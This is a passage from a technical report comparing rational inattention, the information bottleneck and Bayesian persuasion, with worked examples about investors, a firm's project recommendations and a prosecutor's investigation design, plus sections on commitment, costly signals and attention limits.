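where L is the relevant information lost, in nats, and σ² reflects how widely the payoff can vary for a given outcome, averaged over outcomes. For a payoff that stays between a and b, *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) gives the value (b − a)²/4. That is 1/4 for a good project, which returns 0 or 1, and 49/4 for a bad one, which returns 0 or −7. The average is 6.25, and the bound for the half-bit summary is √(2 × 6.25 × 0.158), or 1.41 per project.

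The investors actually lose 0.1, the dossier's full value to them. The bound guarantees a loss below 0.1 only if the summary gives up no more than about a thousandth of a bit. It also shows that a summary with nearly all the relevant information is nearly as good as the original for any bounded payoff, but one that keeps only half may be useless to someone with a high threshold.

Sometimes an analyst has data on two related variables but no payoff to put into the model. Tishby and colleagues started from such a case, speech and its transcripts. Zaidi and colleagues observe that the choice of a loss function is often controversial in statistical learning, and they use the log score when they present the bottleneck as a model of inference. The analyst then doesn't have to invent a penalty for every possible confusion, but has still adopted the log score's penalties, which treat all outcomes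 alike.

### Learning agents that compress towards reward

Reinforcement learning systems learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, so their designers usually have a payoff they can use to decide which information to keep. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) surveys two ways of doing this.

The first limits the information that passes from the agent's current situation S to its action A. The agent maximises the expected value of Q(S,A) subject to I(S;A) ≤ R, where Q is the total reward it can expect after taking that action. Arumugam and colleagues call this a policy information bottleneck, but it has no relevance variable, so in this report's terms it is rational inattention. This problem is harder than the static one because Q depends on what the agent will do later, and the agent's actions affect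 which situations it meets. Programmers usually solve it with variants of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. The agent acts more randomly when R is small and approaches the best policy as R grows.

Arumugam and Van Roy developed the second approach, which concerns what the agent should learn. The agent doesn't know its environment M, the rules that determine each action's consequences and reward. Identifying M completely takes H(M) bits, and for a physical machine this could mean learning much of the physics around it. The designer instead gives the agent a simplified environment M′ to learn, chosen to minimise I(M;M′) while keeping the expected distortion below D.

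One of their distortion measures is the largest squared difference between the optimal Q-values in the two environments, over all situations, actions and time steps. Two environments count as close if every action has nearly the same value in both, however much they differ in other ways. The agent can therefore ignore a predictable detail that has no effect on reward, whereas a bottleneck designed to predict future observations would use bits to encode it.

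The agent learns in episodes of H steps. Before each episode it draws a simplified environment at random according to its current beliefs about the target, and then follows the best policy for that environment. Over K episodes, its expected regret, the reward it misses compared with the best policy for the true environment, is at most

√(ΓK R(D)) + 2K(H + 1)√D,

where Γ is a constant and R(D) is the number of bits needed to identify the target. The first term is the cost of learning, which grows with the square root of the number of episodes. The second is the cost of aiming at an approximation, and the agent goes on paying it in every episode.

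Suppose that Γ = 1 and H = 9, and that identifying the full environment takes 10,000 bits, while identifying a target with D = 0.000001 takes 100. Over 10,000 episodes, the bound is 10,000 for an agent that tries to learn everything and 1,000 + 200 = 1,200 for one with the simplified target. Over 100 million episodes, the bounds are 1 million and 2.1 million, so the agent that tries to learn everything now has the lower bound. How much an agent should try to learn therefore depends on how many episodes it can use what it learns for.

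The inattentive consumer, the network trained with an information bottleneck and Arumugam and Van Roy's learner share a form of optimisation, as Bhandari (2026) says in *Choice at Finite Capacity*. But they differ in more than their budgets, although Bhandari describes them as one object at different budgets. In the dossier example, both signals use half a bit, but only the one designed for the investors' payoff earns the investors anything.

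## Bayesian persuasion: choosing a signal for someone else

The firm, unlike the analyst in the dossier example, has a stake in what the investors decide, since it wants approvals whether or not its projects are good. Kamenica and Gentzkow model this situation with a sender and a receiver who start from the same prior. Before knowing the state, the sender chooses a signal, which is again a table p(t|x). The receiver sees the chosen table and the signal's result, updates her belief by Bayes' rule and takes the action that is best for her. The sender cannot alter or hide the result, a condition economists call commitment.

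### The prosecutor and the judge

In their main example, 30% of defendants are guilty. A judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and minds both kinds of error equally, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 1/2. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. He decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report everything he finds.

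The judge acquits everyone if the prosecutor investigates nothing, and convicts 30% of defendants if he always uncovers the truth. His best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, which is 30 guilty and 30 innocent out of every 100 defendants. The judge is then exactly 50% sure that an incriminated defendant is guilty, so she convicts. She knows the other 40 are innocent and acquits them. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

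The concave envelope gives the same answer. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 at beliefs below 1/2 and 1 at beliefs of 1/2 or above. The envelope of this step function rises in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1/2, 1), so its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

If the investigation cleared some guilty defendants, the prosecutor could incriminate them too, which would add convictions and strengthen the evidence behind the others. If the judge were more than 50% sure when she convicted, he could incriminate a few more innocent people without changing her decision. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove general versions of both points. Under an optimal signal, a receiver who takes the sender's least preferred action is certain that it is right, and whenever she is left uncertain, she is indifferent between two actions, except in special cases.

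The judge gains nothing from the investigation. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right 70% of the time. With the investigation, she is right about 30 guilty and 40 innocent defendants out of 100, which is also 70%. She doesn't lose either, because she could always ignore the evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms people in practice, those people are probably not fully rational.

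### The firm and the investors

The investors' threshold is 7/8. Le Treust and Tomala show that, with no limit on messages, the firm's best signal is therefore to recommend every good project and one in seven of the bad ones. Out of 14 projects, the firm recommends seven good ones and one bad one, so a recommended project is good with probability 7/8. The investors approve these eight, or 4/7 of all projects. They gain 7 on the good ones and lose 7 on the bad one, so they break even.

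A project without a recommendation is certainly bad, and a recommended one leaves h(7/8) = 0.544 bits of uncertainty. The signal therefore carries 1 − 4/7 × 0.544, or 0.69 bits. No budget applies here, so the firm could have sent the full bit, but under Le Treust and Tomala's limit of half a bit it couldn't send even this signal. Investors earn 0.353 per project when they choose their own half-bit signal, and 0 when they rely on the firm's 0.69-bit signal.

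The firm would tell the investors less if their interests were closer to its own. If a bad project cost them 3 instead of 7, their threshold would be 3/4. The firm would then recommend a third of the bad projects and win approval for two thirds of all projects, with a signal of 0.46 bits. If a bad project cost them 1, they would be willing to approve every project without a signal, and the firm would send no information.

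Closer interests can also lead to more disclosure. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a lobbyist whose favourite policy is a weighted average, with weight α on the socially best policy and the rest on a fixed extreme one. A politician wants the socially best policy and sets policy at her expectation of it. Apart from terms whose average is the same under every signal, the lobbyist's payoff is then (2α − 1) times the square of that expectation. This is convex if α is above 1/2, so the lobbyist commissions a study that reveals everything. If α is below 1/2, it is concave and the lobbyist commissions no study. The fixed policy affects only the other terms, so the lobbyist's choice doesn't depend on how extreme it is.

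At a belief of exactly 7/8, the investors are indifferent, and the model assumes that they approve. This assumption is harmless here because if the firm recommends 14% of bad projects instead of one in seven (14.3%), the investors strictly prefer to approve, and the firm loses only about a tenth of a percentage point of approvals. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) shows that in finite models, the way the receiver breaks ties doesn't affect the sender's payoff if each action that is optimal for the receiver at some belief is the only optimal action at some belief. The paper also gives an exception, in which a judge regards life imprisonment and the death penalty as equally just, while the prosecutor prefers an acquittal to an execution. If 25% of defendants are guilty, the usual investigation earns the prosecutor 0.5 when the judge chooses prison and −0.5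 when she chooses death, so a prosecutor who expects the death penalty would do better to reveal nothing.

### Scarce bits and conflicting interests

In all three models, a concave envelope gives the best signal. The table uses the project example, with λ = 0.675 for rational inattention and β = 1.786 for the bottleneck. In the table, q is the belief that the project is good, except in the bottleneck column, where it is the belief that the dossier reads "good".

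| | Rational inattention | Information bottleneck | Bayesian persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the signal | The person who acts on it | An analyst, who need not know its use | A sender, for a receiver who acts on it |
| Whose payoff counts | The chooser's own | Nobody's in particular (in effect, a forecaster's log score) | The sender's |
| What limits information | A price or budget for bits | A price or budget for bits | The receiver's freedom to act in her own interest |
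| Function under the envelope | Payoff plus λ times entropy | Entropy of x over β, minus entropy of y | The sender's payoff at each belief |
| The same for the projects | max(0, 8q − 7) + λh(q) | h(q)/β − h(0.1 + 0.8q) | 1 if q ≥ 7/8, otherwise 0 |
| Beliefs after the signal | 0.227 and 1.000 | 0.11 and 0.89 | 0 and 0.875 |
| Bits about the state | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Caplin and Dean noticed this overlap between inattention and persuasion. In their comparison, the cost of information constrains an inattentive person, while the receiver's choice of action constrains a sender.

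Inattention and the bottleneck drop information because bits are scarce, whereas persuasion drops it because interests conflict. As λ falls to zero, inattentive investors learn the quality of every project, and as β grows without limit, the analyst passes on everything in the dossier that bears on quality. The firm can already send as many bits as it likes, but it still mixes one bad project in seven with the good ones. It would stop only if its interests changed. If it shared the investors' payoff, the function under its envelope would be max(0, 8q − 7), which is convex, so it would disclose everything. A faster channel would therefore help investors who choose their own signal, but not investors who depend on the firm.

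The two causes also leave the investors unsure about different projects. When they pay for their own information, nearly all their doubt is about the projects they reject. When the firm chooses the information, they are certain about the projects they reject and unsure about the ones they approve.

### Could an observer tell the models apart?

Suppose an outsider sees which projects the investors approve and later learns which were good, but never sees the signal. If the investors held the same belief each time they approved a project, the outsider can infer that belief from the share of approved projects that were good. In *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion*, Mensch (2026) asks when some sender, possibly a hidden one, could have produced such data. The observer knows the prior and the chooser's payoffs, but not the sender's. A sender indifferent to every outcome could have sent any signal, so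 Mensch considers only senders who inform people when they strictly gain by it.

The test consists of two axioms. One, No Improving Action Switches, is standard in this field and requires every action to be the best one available at the belief it reveals. Investors who approved a group of projects of which only 80% were good would violate it. Rationally inattentive people must satisfy it too.

Mensch's new axiom rules out certain rearrangements of beliefs. The observer takes data from one or more menus (lists of available actions) and tries to replace the revealed beliefs with others. In each menu, the new beliefs must average to the prior, and each action must still be the best one at the beliefs assigned to it. Averaged over the menus, each action must also occur as often in each state as before. The data violate the axiom if such a rearrangement can sometimes leave people at their prior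 in a menu where the original signal always changed their beliefs.

Any sender would be equally happy with the rearrangement, because the same actions occur in the same states. But a sender who gains from persuasion could then do better by informing the people whose beliefs stayed at the prior, so the original signal wasn't the sender's best. Mensch also proves the converse, that data satisfying both axioms are always consistent with some sender. A linear programme can check the axioms, at least when there are few states.

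The investors' own half-bit signal fails this test. They reject projects at a belief of 0.227, which the observer can split into 0 (55% of the time) and 1/2 (45%). They would reject at both beliefs, so no decision changes, but the split leaves 29% of all projects at the prior. No sender who gained from persuasion would have chosen this signal. The firm's signal passes because its rejections occur at a belief of 0, which nobody can split. But investors who had to pay for information would never buy the firm's signal, since it earns them no more than rejecting everything. In this case, one set of choices can separate the two explanations.

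Mensch gives an example of choices that fit inattention but not persuasion, with four actions and a prior of 0.5. The signal leads to beliefs of 0.4 and 0.8, and at 0.4 the person takes the same action as they would without a signal. The observer can replace the belief of 0.4 with 0.2 a third of the time and 0.5 the rest of the time without changing the action, which rules out persuasion. To explain the choices by inattention, Mensch uses a posterior-separable cost, meaning one equal to the expected fall in some measure of uncertainty. Mensch chooses a measure other than Shannon entropy, under which moving beliefs within the range from 0.4 to 0.8 has no cost and moving them outside it has a high cost.

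In the reverse example, a person faces two menus. Knowing the state would raise their expected payoff by 0.19 in the first and by 0.33 in the second, yet they learn the state exactly in the first and learn nothing in the second. No fixed cost of information can explain this, since anyone who would learn the state for a gain of 0.19 would also learn it for a gain of 0.33. A sender can explain it, because in Mensch's numbers revealing the state raises the sender's payoff from 0.4 to 0.7 in the first menu and lowers it from 0.3 to 0 in the second.

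If people learn less when more is at stake, that is therefore a good sign that somebody else is choosing their information. Changing the prior is less revealing, because the optimal posteriors do not change under persuasion, rational inattention or the bottleneck. For example, if 60% of projects were good, the firm would still lead the investors to beliefs of 0 and 7/8, and they would approve 69% of projects.

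Some data fit more than one explanation. If a person always takes the right action, their information may be free, or it may come from a sender who shares their interests. Mensch has a stricter test for senders like the prosecutor, who care only about which action the receiver takes. In an example with three states, perfectly accurate choices fail this test because such a sender could have obtained the same actions while revealing less.

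Few datasets from outside the laboratory would support such a test. The observer needs to know the true state, the prior and the chooser's payoffs, and needs to see many decisions from the same menu by people with the same preferences. People also make mistakes, so a practical test has to tolerate some error. Mensch suggests studying news websites with a political slant, where a researcher could record how editors present stories and what readers click on. The researcher would still have to make assumptions about readers' priors.

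### Does the sender have to commit?

Without commitment, the firm would call every project good, the investors would ignore it, and no projects would be approved. *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets* (2023) cites Lipnowski and Ravid's general result that the quasiconcave envelope replaces the concave envelope when the sender can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. The quasiconcave envelope is the smallest function on or above the graph that never falls and then rises again. The firm's graph never falls, so it is its own quasiconcave envelope, and its height at the prior is 0. Commitment therefore raises the share of projects approved from 0 to 4/7.

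Kamenica and Gentzkow accept that the commitment assumption is strong but point to settings where it is reasonable. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and prosecutors willingly disclose the rest. Medical journals require researchers to register a trial before they enrol patients. Frechette (2017) reported a laboratory experiment in which senders worked out how to exploit commitment and receivers worked out how to react. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication can give the sender more, so the model sets an upper limit on how well the sender can do even where commitment fails, although an upper limit is much less informative than a prediction.

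*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) divides the commitment assumption into three parts: the receiver knows what information the sender gathered, she sees all of it, and the sender cannot fake it. The paper keeps only the ban on faking. In its model, the sender secretly runs as many studies as circumstances allow and shows the receiver a selection. The sender can still get the full persuasion payoff in equilibrium, provided that at least one study is always possible and the receiver has an action that punishes unexpected disclosures.

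The sender manages this by making each study stricter. Suppose that after every study of a project, the firm has an even chance of being able to run another. Each study passes every good project and 1 in 13 bad ones. The firm repeats the study as often as it can and shows the investors a pass if it gets one. A bad project then gets at least one pass with probability 1/7. If the investors took a pass at face value, they would be 93% sure the project was good, but they allow for hidden failures and are only 7/8, or 87.5%, sure.

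A weakness of this result is that it puts no restriction on what the receiver believes after an unexpected disclosure, so investors might reject a project even when the firm proved it was good. Arieli and Stewart extend the result to beliefs that respect the evidence, under a stronger condition on punishments. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, require beliefs to respect the evidence throughout. Their sender commits to one public study but may secretly run more. The prosecutor and the firm can each still get their full payoff in some equilibrium, because neither can gain from a further study. The firm already has approval if the project is recommended, and the project is certainly bad if it isn't.

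The full payoff is harder to secure when the receiver has a middle option. In an example by Dai and colleagues, the sender earns 0 if the receiver's belief in the good state is below 1/3, 2 if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and 3 if it is above 2/3. In the middle range, the sender is tempted to run a secret study and show it only if the news is good. A receiver who doesn't know how many studies the sender can run will suspect this, and if she is uncertain enough, no equilibrium gives the sender the full payoff. Her suspicion would be realistic, given a finding cited by Dai and colleagues that only 41% of 4,209 clinical trials legally required to report results did so within the one-year limit.

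Sometimes the receiver can see only how often the sender uses each label, as when a university publishes its distribution of grades. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a policy credible if the sender cannot gain by relabelling cases without changing how often each label is used. The firm could swap a good project for a bad one, but it would gain nothing because it values all approvals equally. Its policy is therefore credible, as is any policy of a sender whose payoff does not depend on the state.

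The used-car seller in Lin and Liu's example is in a worse position. There, 30% of cars are good, and a seller who could commit would sell 60% of all cars, just as the prosecutor convicts 60% of defendants. But only the good cars are worth anything to the seller if unsold, so the seller would fail them and pass bad ones in their place. Buyers expect this, so they buy nothing. Similarly, investors could not trust the firm's labels if it even slightly preferred to keep its good projects.

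Reputation can also replace commitment. In *Persuasion for the long run*, a sender meets a series of receivers who see a record of the sender's past accuracy. Coarse summary statistics, like those common online, can support the full persuasion outcome without any loss to the sender. A complete public record often cannot, because receivers must then sometimes punish the sender even in equilibrium.

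*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (2022) considers a sender who commissions a study and has some chance of being able to change the report. A higher chance of tampering can benefit the receiver and can make the sender's payoff drop suddenly. In the project example, if the firm can change a report with a probability of up to 1/7, it makes the study stricter to compensate and still gets 4/7 of projects approved. Above 1/7, even a perfect study followed by possible tampering leaves the investors less than 7/8 sure, so they approve nothing.

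## Persuasion when communication or attention is limited

So far the firm could send as many bits as it liked, and the investors could read them all without effort. In practice, producing evidence costs money, meetings have a fixed length and readers skim. A limit can therefore apply to the sender, the channel or the receiver, and who gains from it depends on which of the three it applies to.

### Costly persuasion

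In *Costly Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) add a cost to the sender's choice of signal. The concave-envelope method may then not work, because it requires the sender's payoff to depend only on the receiver's posterior. With an arbitrary cost, the payoff also depends on which signal produced that posterior, so there is no single function of the posterior whose envelope can be taken.

The method still works if the cost is posterior-separable, because each posterior then has its own share of the cost, which can be subtracted from the payoff at that posterior. If the firm pays k per nat in the project example, the function under the envelope is 1 for q ≥ 7/8 and 0 otherwise, plus k times the entropy h(q). Not every reasonable cost has this form. Gentzkow and Kamenica mention a test with two possible results whose cost is the sum of its accuracies in the two states, which no measure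 of uncertainty can reproduce.

The firm still aims for a belief of exactly 7/8 when it recommends a project, but it stops proving that the others are bad. Entropy is infinitely steep at a belief of 0, so the last step to certainty always costs more than it earns. The highest line over the prior touches the curve at a lower belief p that satisfies

k D(7/8‖p) = 1, with the divergence in nats.

At k = 1, p is 0.21 and the investors approve 43% of projects instead of 57%. When k is above about 3.2, the firm sends nothing. The investors still break even whatever the value of k.

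Gentzkow and Kamenica measure the fall in uncertainty from a fixed reference belief rather than from the prior. Their reason is that the cost of a drug trial or a forensic test should depend on what the test does, not on what people believed beforehand. In their prosecutor example, the reference belief is 1/2, although 30% of defendants are guilty. At a cost of 2 per nat, they find that acquitted defendants have a 15% probability of guilt and the prosecutor wins 43% of cases, down from 60% when information is free. They convert the posteriors to the reference belief but not the frequencies of the test results. With both converted, the figures are 13% and 46%. The method is unaffected, because the missing conversion factor also depends only on the posterior.

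Higher signal costs always hurt the sender but can help the receiver. Gentzkow and Kamenica construct an example with two separate questions in which the receiver benefits. The sender answers only the question that matters less to the receiver when signals have no cost, but with a small cost, the sender's best signal also gives some information about the other question.

### Half as many messages as projects

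Le Treust and Tomala put the limit on the channel. The firm has n projects and n/2 yes-or-no messages, and sending them costs nothing.

A straightforward plan is to pick half of the projects and persuade the investors about each of those in the usual way. The investors then approve 4/7 of that half, or 2/7 (29%) of all projects.

The firm does better by pairing the projects and sending one message per pair: "yes" if both projects are good, "no" if both are bad, and "yes" with probability 1/6 if only one is good. The probability of a "yes" is then 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/3. After a "yes", both projects are good with probability 3/4, and each is the only good one with probability 1/8. Each project is therefore good with probability 7/8, and the investors approve both. The firm gets 1/3 of projects approved, even though some approved pairs contain a project it knows is bad.

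The message about the pair still leaves some capacity unused. It is "no" two thirds of the time and partly random, so it carries only 0.59 bits about the pair, while a yes-or-no message can carry up to 1 bit. With longer lists of projects, the firm can use the remaining capacity. Le Treust and Tomala prove that no scheme, for any number of projects, does better than the best single-project signal limited to half a bit, and that with enough projects the firm can get as close to that bound as it likes.

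The upper bound follows from the data processing inequality. The n/2 messages carry at most n/2 bits about the whole list. Because the projects are independent, the information about each project sums to at most n/2 bits, an average of at most half a bit per project.

The proof that the bound can be reached starts with Shannon's coding theorem. The firm and the investors agree in advance on a long book of possible recommendation lists, and the firm sends the number of a list that fits the actual projects well enough. The investors then use the entire message to form their own belief about each project, and approve it only if that belief reaches 7/8, whereas a receiver in engineering would take the decoded list at face value. The proof therefore needs a new step, which shows that the investors' beliefs are close to the intended ones for nearly all projects. The firm aims for beliefs slightly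 above 7/8, so small deviations don't change the decision.

What remains is to find the best half-bit signal for the firm:

- As before, the firm aims for a belief of exactly 7/8 when it recommends a project. Higher beliefs would also use more bits, because they leave less entropy.
- All rejected projects should share one belief, p, because merging signals that lead to the same decision saves bits.
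- The firm should use the whole budget, because a lower p allows more approvals.

If a is the share of projects approved, Bayes plausibility and the budget give

1/2 = (7/8)a + p(1 − a) and 1/2 = a h(7/8) + (1 − a) h(p).

The second equation says that half a bit of uncertainty must remain on average, since the prior has one bit and the signal removes half. The solution is a = 0.519 and p = 0.095. The investors could use the same number of bits very differently if they chose the signal themselves:

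| Who designs the signal | Bits per project | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | All projects approved | Investors' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, no limit | 0.69 | 100% | 14% | 57% | 0 |
| Firm, half a bit | 0.50 | 91% | 13% | 52% | 0 |
| Investors, half a bit | 0.50 | 71% | almost none | 35% | 0.35 |

The narrow channel lowers the firm's approval rate by five percentage points without benefiting the investors. The firm uses the available bits to get as many bad projects approved as the threshold allows, whereas the investors would use them to screen bad projects out.

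When the firm encodes many projects together, noise matters only through its effect on the channel's capacity, the most bits the channel can carry per use. Suppose the firm has one message per project but each message flips with probability 1/4. With a single project, no message can raise the investors' belief above 3/4, so they never approve. If the firm encodes many projects together, it can get nearly 30% of them approved through the same channel. For a single decision, the theorem gives only an upper bound. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2026) studies the best signal when there are few messages and no long list of decisions to encode.

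### A price that nobody assumed

Le Treust and Tomala assume only a count of messages. Yet their firm behaves as if somebody charged it for mutual information. By the usual method for constrained problems, there is a price s at which the best half-bit signal also maximises

share approved − s × (bits used − ½).

Here s is about 0.41 per bit, or 0.59 per nat, so another hundredth of a bit per project would raise the firm's approval rate by about 0.4 percentage points. If the firm could send any signal but its payoff fell by 0.59 for each nat, as in costly persuasion, it would choose exactly the same signal.

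This gives one reason to measure the cost of information in Shannon's units, which follow from counting messages when there are many similar decisions. However, the price changes with the payoffs and the channel, so it is not a fixed feature of the firm. It falls to zero once the channel carries 0.69 bits per project, because the firm has no use for more.

With a bit budget, a sender may need one more signal than there are states, which never happens without a budget. In another example from Le Treust and Tomala, exactly one of two rival projects is good, and the firm earns its fee if the investors fund either. Through the channel that flips a quarter of messages, promoting only one project gets funding 30% of the time. The best plan uses three signals and gets funding 41% of the time. One signal for each project raises the investors' belief in it to 7/8, and the third leaves their belief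 at 1/2, which uses no bits.

### Receivers who pay to read

When reading takes effort, investors ignore the firm's usual signal. The signal leaves them indifferent about recommended projects, so they gain nothing by reading it.

*Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019) models a receiver who knows how the sender designed the signal X and chooses how closely to read it. Reading gives her a perception M and lowers her utility in proportion to I(X;M). The sender therefore sets the "state" and the "prior" of the receiver's rational inattention problem.

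Suppose that reading costs the investors 0.1 per nat, and that the firm recommends all good projects and some bad ones. Solving the investors' problem for each such signal shows that the firm should recommend 8% of bad projects instead of 14%. A recommended project is then 93% likely to be good, which makes the recommendations worth reading. The investors approve 53% of projects and gain 0.16 per project after subtracting the cost of reading, whereas they would gain nothing if reading were free.

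The firm is more honest when the price of attention is higher. Above a price of about 0.3, recommending any bad projects loses the firm more through reduced attention than it gains in approvals, so the best of these signals is fully truthful. At 0.675, the investors therefore face the same problem they solved on their own, and they approve 35% of projects. Bloedel and Segal (2021), in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, likewise find that higher attention costs tend to lead to more informative disclosure. They also find that a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's may make mistakes more likely by distracting the receiver with details about the states in which the two disagree.

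Their cost has two parts:

I(X;M) = I(S;M) + I(X;M|S), where S is the state.

The second part is attention spent on noise in the signal. At a price of 0.1, the investors process 0.65 nats per project. About 0.52 of these concern the project's quality, and the other 0.13 concern which bad projects the firm happened to let through.

In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) assume that the receiver bears a cost only for what she learns about the state, and that she can learn no more than the sender discloses. Their later paper describes this as the cost of processing available data, whereas Bloedel and Segal model the cost of deciphering a message. Dong Wei has since applied this version to a sender with interests of his own. According to Dall'Ara (2024), in *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, the best signal then has two values, and the receiver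 attends to it fully. In the firm's case, with the price still at 0.1 and Shannon's measure of the cost, recommended projects are 92% likely to be good and the others 1.5%. The firm can no longer signal with certainty that a project is bad, because the investors would not bother to learn the last fraction of a bit. It still does slightly better than before, with 53.6% of projects approved instead of 53.2%.

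Dall'Ara's own model uses a cruder form of attention, in which the receiver's effort sets the probability that she sees the signal at all. If she doesn't see it, she acts on her prior. Receivers differ in how burdensome they find effort and in how good a project must be before they prefer it to their alternative, and the sender can't observe either. Information is most valuable to receivers who are nearly undecided beforehand, so they are the ones who make the effort. Dall'Ara proves that a single report can produce the same effort and the same actions as a menu of reports for different receivers, so the sender gains nothing by offering a menu.

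If the receivers' thresholds cluster around one value, the best report is what economists call an upper censorship. It gives the exact quality of every project below some cut-off and shows only that the rest are above it. If attending to the report takes receivers a small amount of effort, the sender reveals more than it would if attention took no effort.

Competition between senders can increase disclosure. In *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019), two senders each want the receiver to choose them, and full disclosure by both is an equilibrium. Because attention is costly, the receiver never uses everything that either sender reveals. If one sender hides something, she can learn more about the other and choose almost as well. The argument fails if attention has no cost, because she then has no unused information to turn to.

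### When a well-meaning adviser should withhold

Suppose the sender is an adviser who only wants the receiver to decide well. If the receiver has a fixed limit on how much information she can process, the adviser should disclose everything, because she will process as much as she can anyway and more disclosure gives her more options for what to process. The adviser may have reason to withhold information if processing more takes the receiver more effort and the adviser ignores that effort, because the adviser then wants her to be more attentive than she would choose to be.

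Lipnowski and colleagues prove that full disclosure is best for every decision problem if and only if there are two states. If projects are either good or bad, information can only help investors tell which is which, so the adviser cannot redirect their attention to something more useful. The adviser can sometimes do this when there are three or more states.

Suppose projects return −9, −3, 3 or 9, each with probability 1/4, and attention costs 1 per nat. If the adviser discloses the returns, the logit formula implies that investors make the wrong decision on 4.7% of the projects that return ±3 and about 0.01% of those that return ±9. These mistakes cost them an average of 0.072 per project. If the adviser says only "gain" or "loss", each word means an average gain or loss of 6, so investors make the wrong decision on 0.25% of projects and lose an average of 0.015 per project.

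The coarser report works because it groups large stakes with small ones, so the investors can no longer relax when the stakes are small. They process 0.68 nats per project instead of 0.60, but once their effort is counted, they are worse off by about 0.02 per project. A receiver who sees everything could always choose to read only the coarse version, so withholding information can help her only if her effort is ignored. Ignoring effort is more appropriate for a doctor who wants a patient to choose the right treatment than for a friend who also cares about the patient's time.

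In symmetric examples like this one, merging returns reduces the loss from mistakes when both returns are more than about 2.4 times the price of attention, and increases it when both are less. Similarly, Bloedel and Segal's aligned sender fully reveals the states in which little is at stake and pools those with intermediate and high stakes. *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, Bloedel's summary for general readers, describes this as withholding information about "extreme" states. The sender gives a definite recommendation when the right action is clear-cut and otherwise lets the receiver learn for herself.

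Even this sender needs commitment. Without it, the adviser would be tempted to describe every small gain as a large one so that the investors read more carefully. The investors would learn to discount such claims, and Bloedel and Segal show that the adviser could then communicate at most the sign of the return.

In Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2022), in *Optimal Attention Management*, a teacher prepares a student for an exam in which each statement is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student can give any answer between −1 and 1 and loses the squared error. Attention costs κ times the squared distance between the student's beliefs before and after learning. If the three kinds of statement are equally common, the best lesson depends on κ as follows:

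| Cost κ | What the teacher does |
|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | Teaches everything |
| 0.5 to 0.86 | Presents some true and false statements as uncertain |
| 0.86 to 1.5 | Presents all uncertain statements as true, or all as false |
| 1.5 to 2 | Presents some uncertain statements as true and the rest as false |
| above 2 | Teaches nothing, since the student would not pay attention |

At κ = 0.7, a student who was taught everything would not learn "uncertain" as a separate category, but would sort the uncertain statements evenly into true and false and hedge every answer, losing 0.22 on average. The teacher does better by presenting 13.5% of the true and false statements as uncertain. This makes the middle category less pure, so telling it apart from the others takes less attention, while the answers still differ by a full point. The student then finds all three categories worth learning and loses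 only 0.09.

### Receivers who can investigate for themselves

The investors might also check the firm's recommendations against their own sources. In *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková and Montes, 2021), the receiver sees the sender's signal and can then acquire any further signal about the state at a posterior-separable cost.

They show that there is always an equilibrium in which she buys nothing. Whatever she would have found out, the sender could have told her for free, with the same effect on her actions. The sender can therefore restrict itself to beliefs at which she would act without investigating. With Shannon's cost, the condition for these beliefs is the one for unused actions in rational inattention. The investors approve without checking if

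q exp(−1/λ) + (1 − q) exp(7/λ) ≤ 1,

where λ is now the price of their own investigation. The firm aims for the lowest such q:

| Price of investigating, per nat | Belief on approval | Projects approved | Investors' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.675 | 1.000 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.944 | 53% | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.896 | 56% | 0.09 |
| Cannot investigate | 0.875 | 57% | 0 |

At 0.675, investors who relied only on their own research would earn 0.35 per project before paying for it. When the firm tries to forestall that research, they earn almost 0.50 and pay nothing. The threat of research works even at prices too high for them to investigate from their prior of 1/2. At a belief of 7/8, they are indifferent between approving and rejecting, so even a little information is useful, and the first small amount costs almost nothing.

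Matysková and Montes prove that with two states and two actions, making investigation easier never hurts the receiver if the sender can gain by persuading her, but with more actions it can. In their example, the state is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the receiver chooses a whole number from −2 to 2. She wants it to be twice the state, the sender wants it to equal the state, and each one's loss is the squared error. The sender therefore leaves her just unsure enough to choose −1 or 1 rather than −2 or 2. If she cannot investigate, the sender makes her 7/8 sure of the likelier state. If she can investigate, and each nat she learns lowers her payoff by 15, a belief of 7/8 would lead her to look further and perhaps choose 2, so the sender stops at 0.844. She never investigates, but her expected loss rises from 2 to 2.25 because the sender tells her less. If investigating becomes easy enough,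 the sender reveals the state.

The result that the receiver never investigates depends on her being able to buy any signal she likes. If her only option is one fixed test at a fixed fee, the sender may prefer to leave her with a belief at which she runs the test. *Existence of equilibria in persuasion games with costly information acquisition* (Montes, 2025) gives an example with a different information cost in which the sender has no best strategy.

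## Is mutual information the right measure of the budget?

Rational inattention uses mutual information to measure what a signal costs. The case for doing so has three premises:

1. People can process only a limited amount of information.
2. Within that limit, they can have a signal of any form.
3. The cost of a signal depends only on how many bits it carries about the state, and not on what those bits are about.

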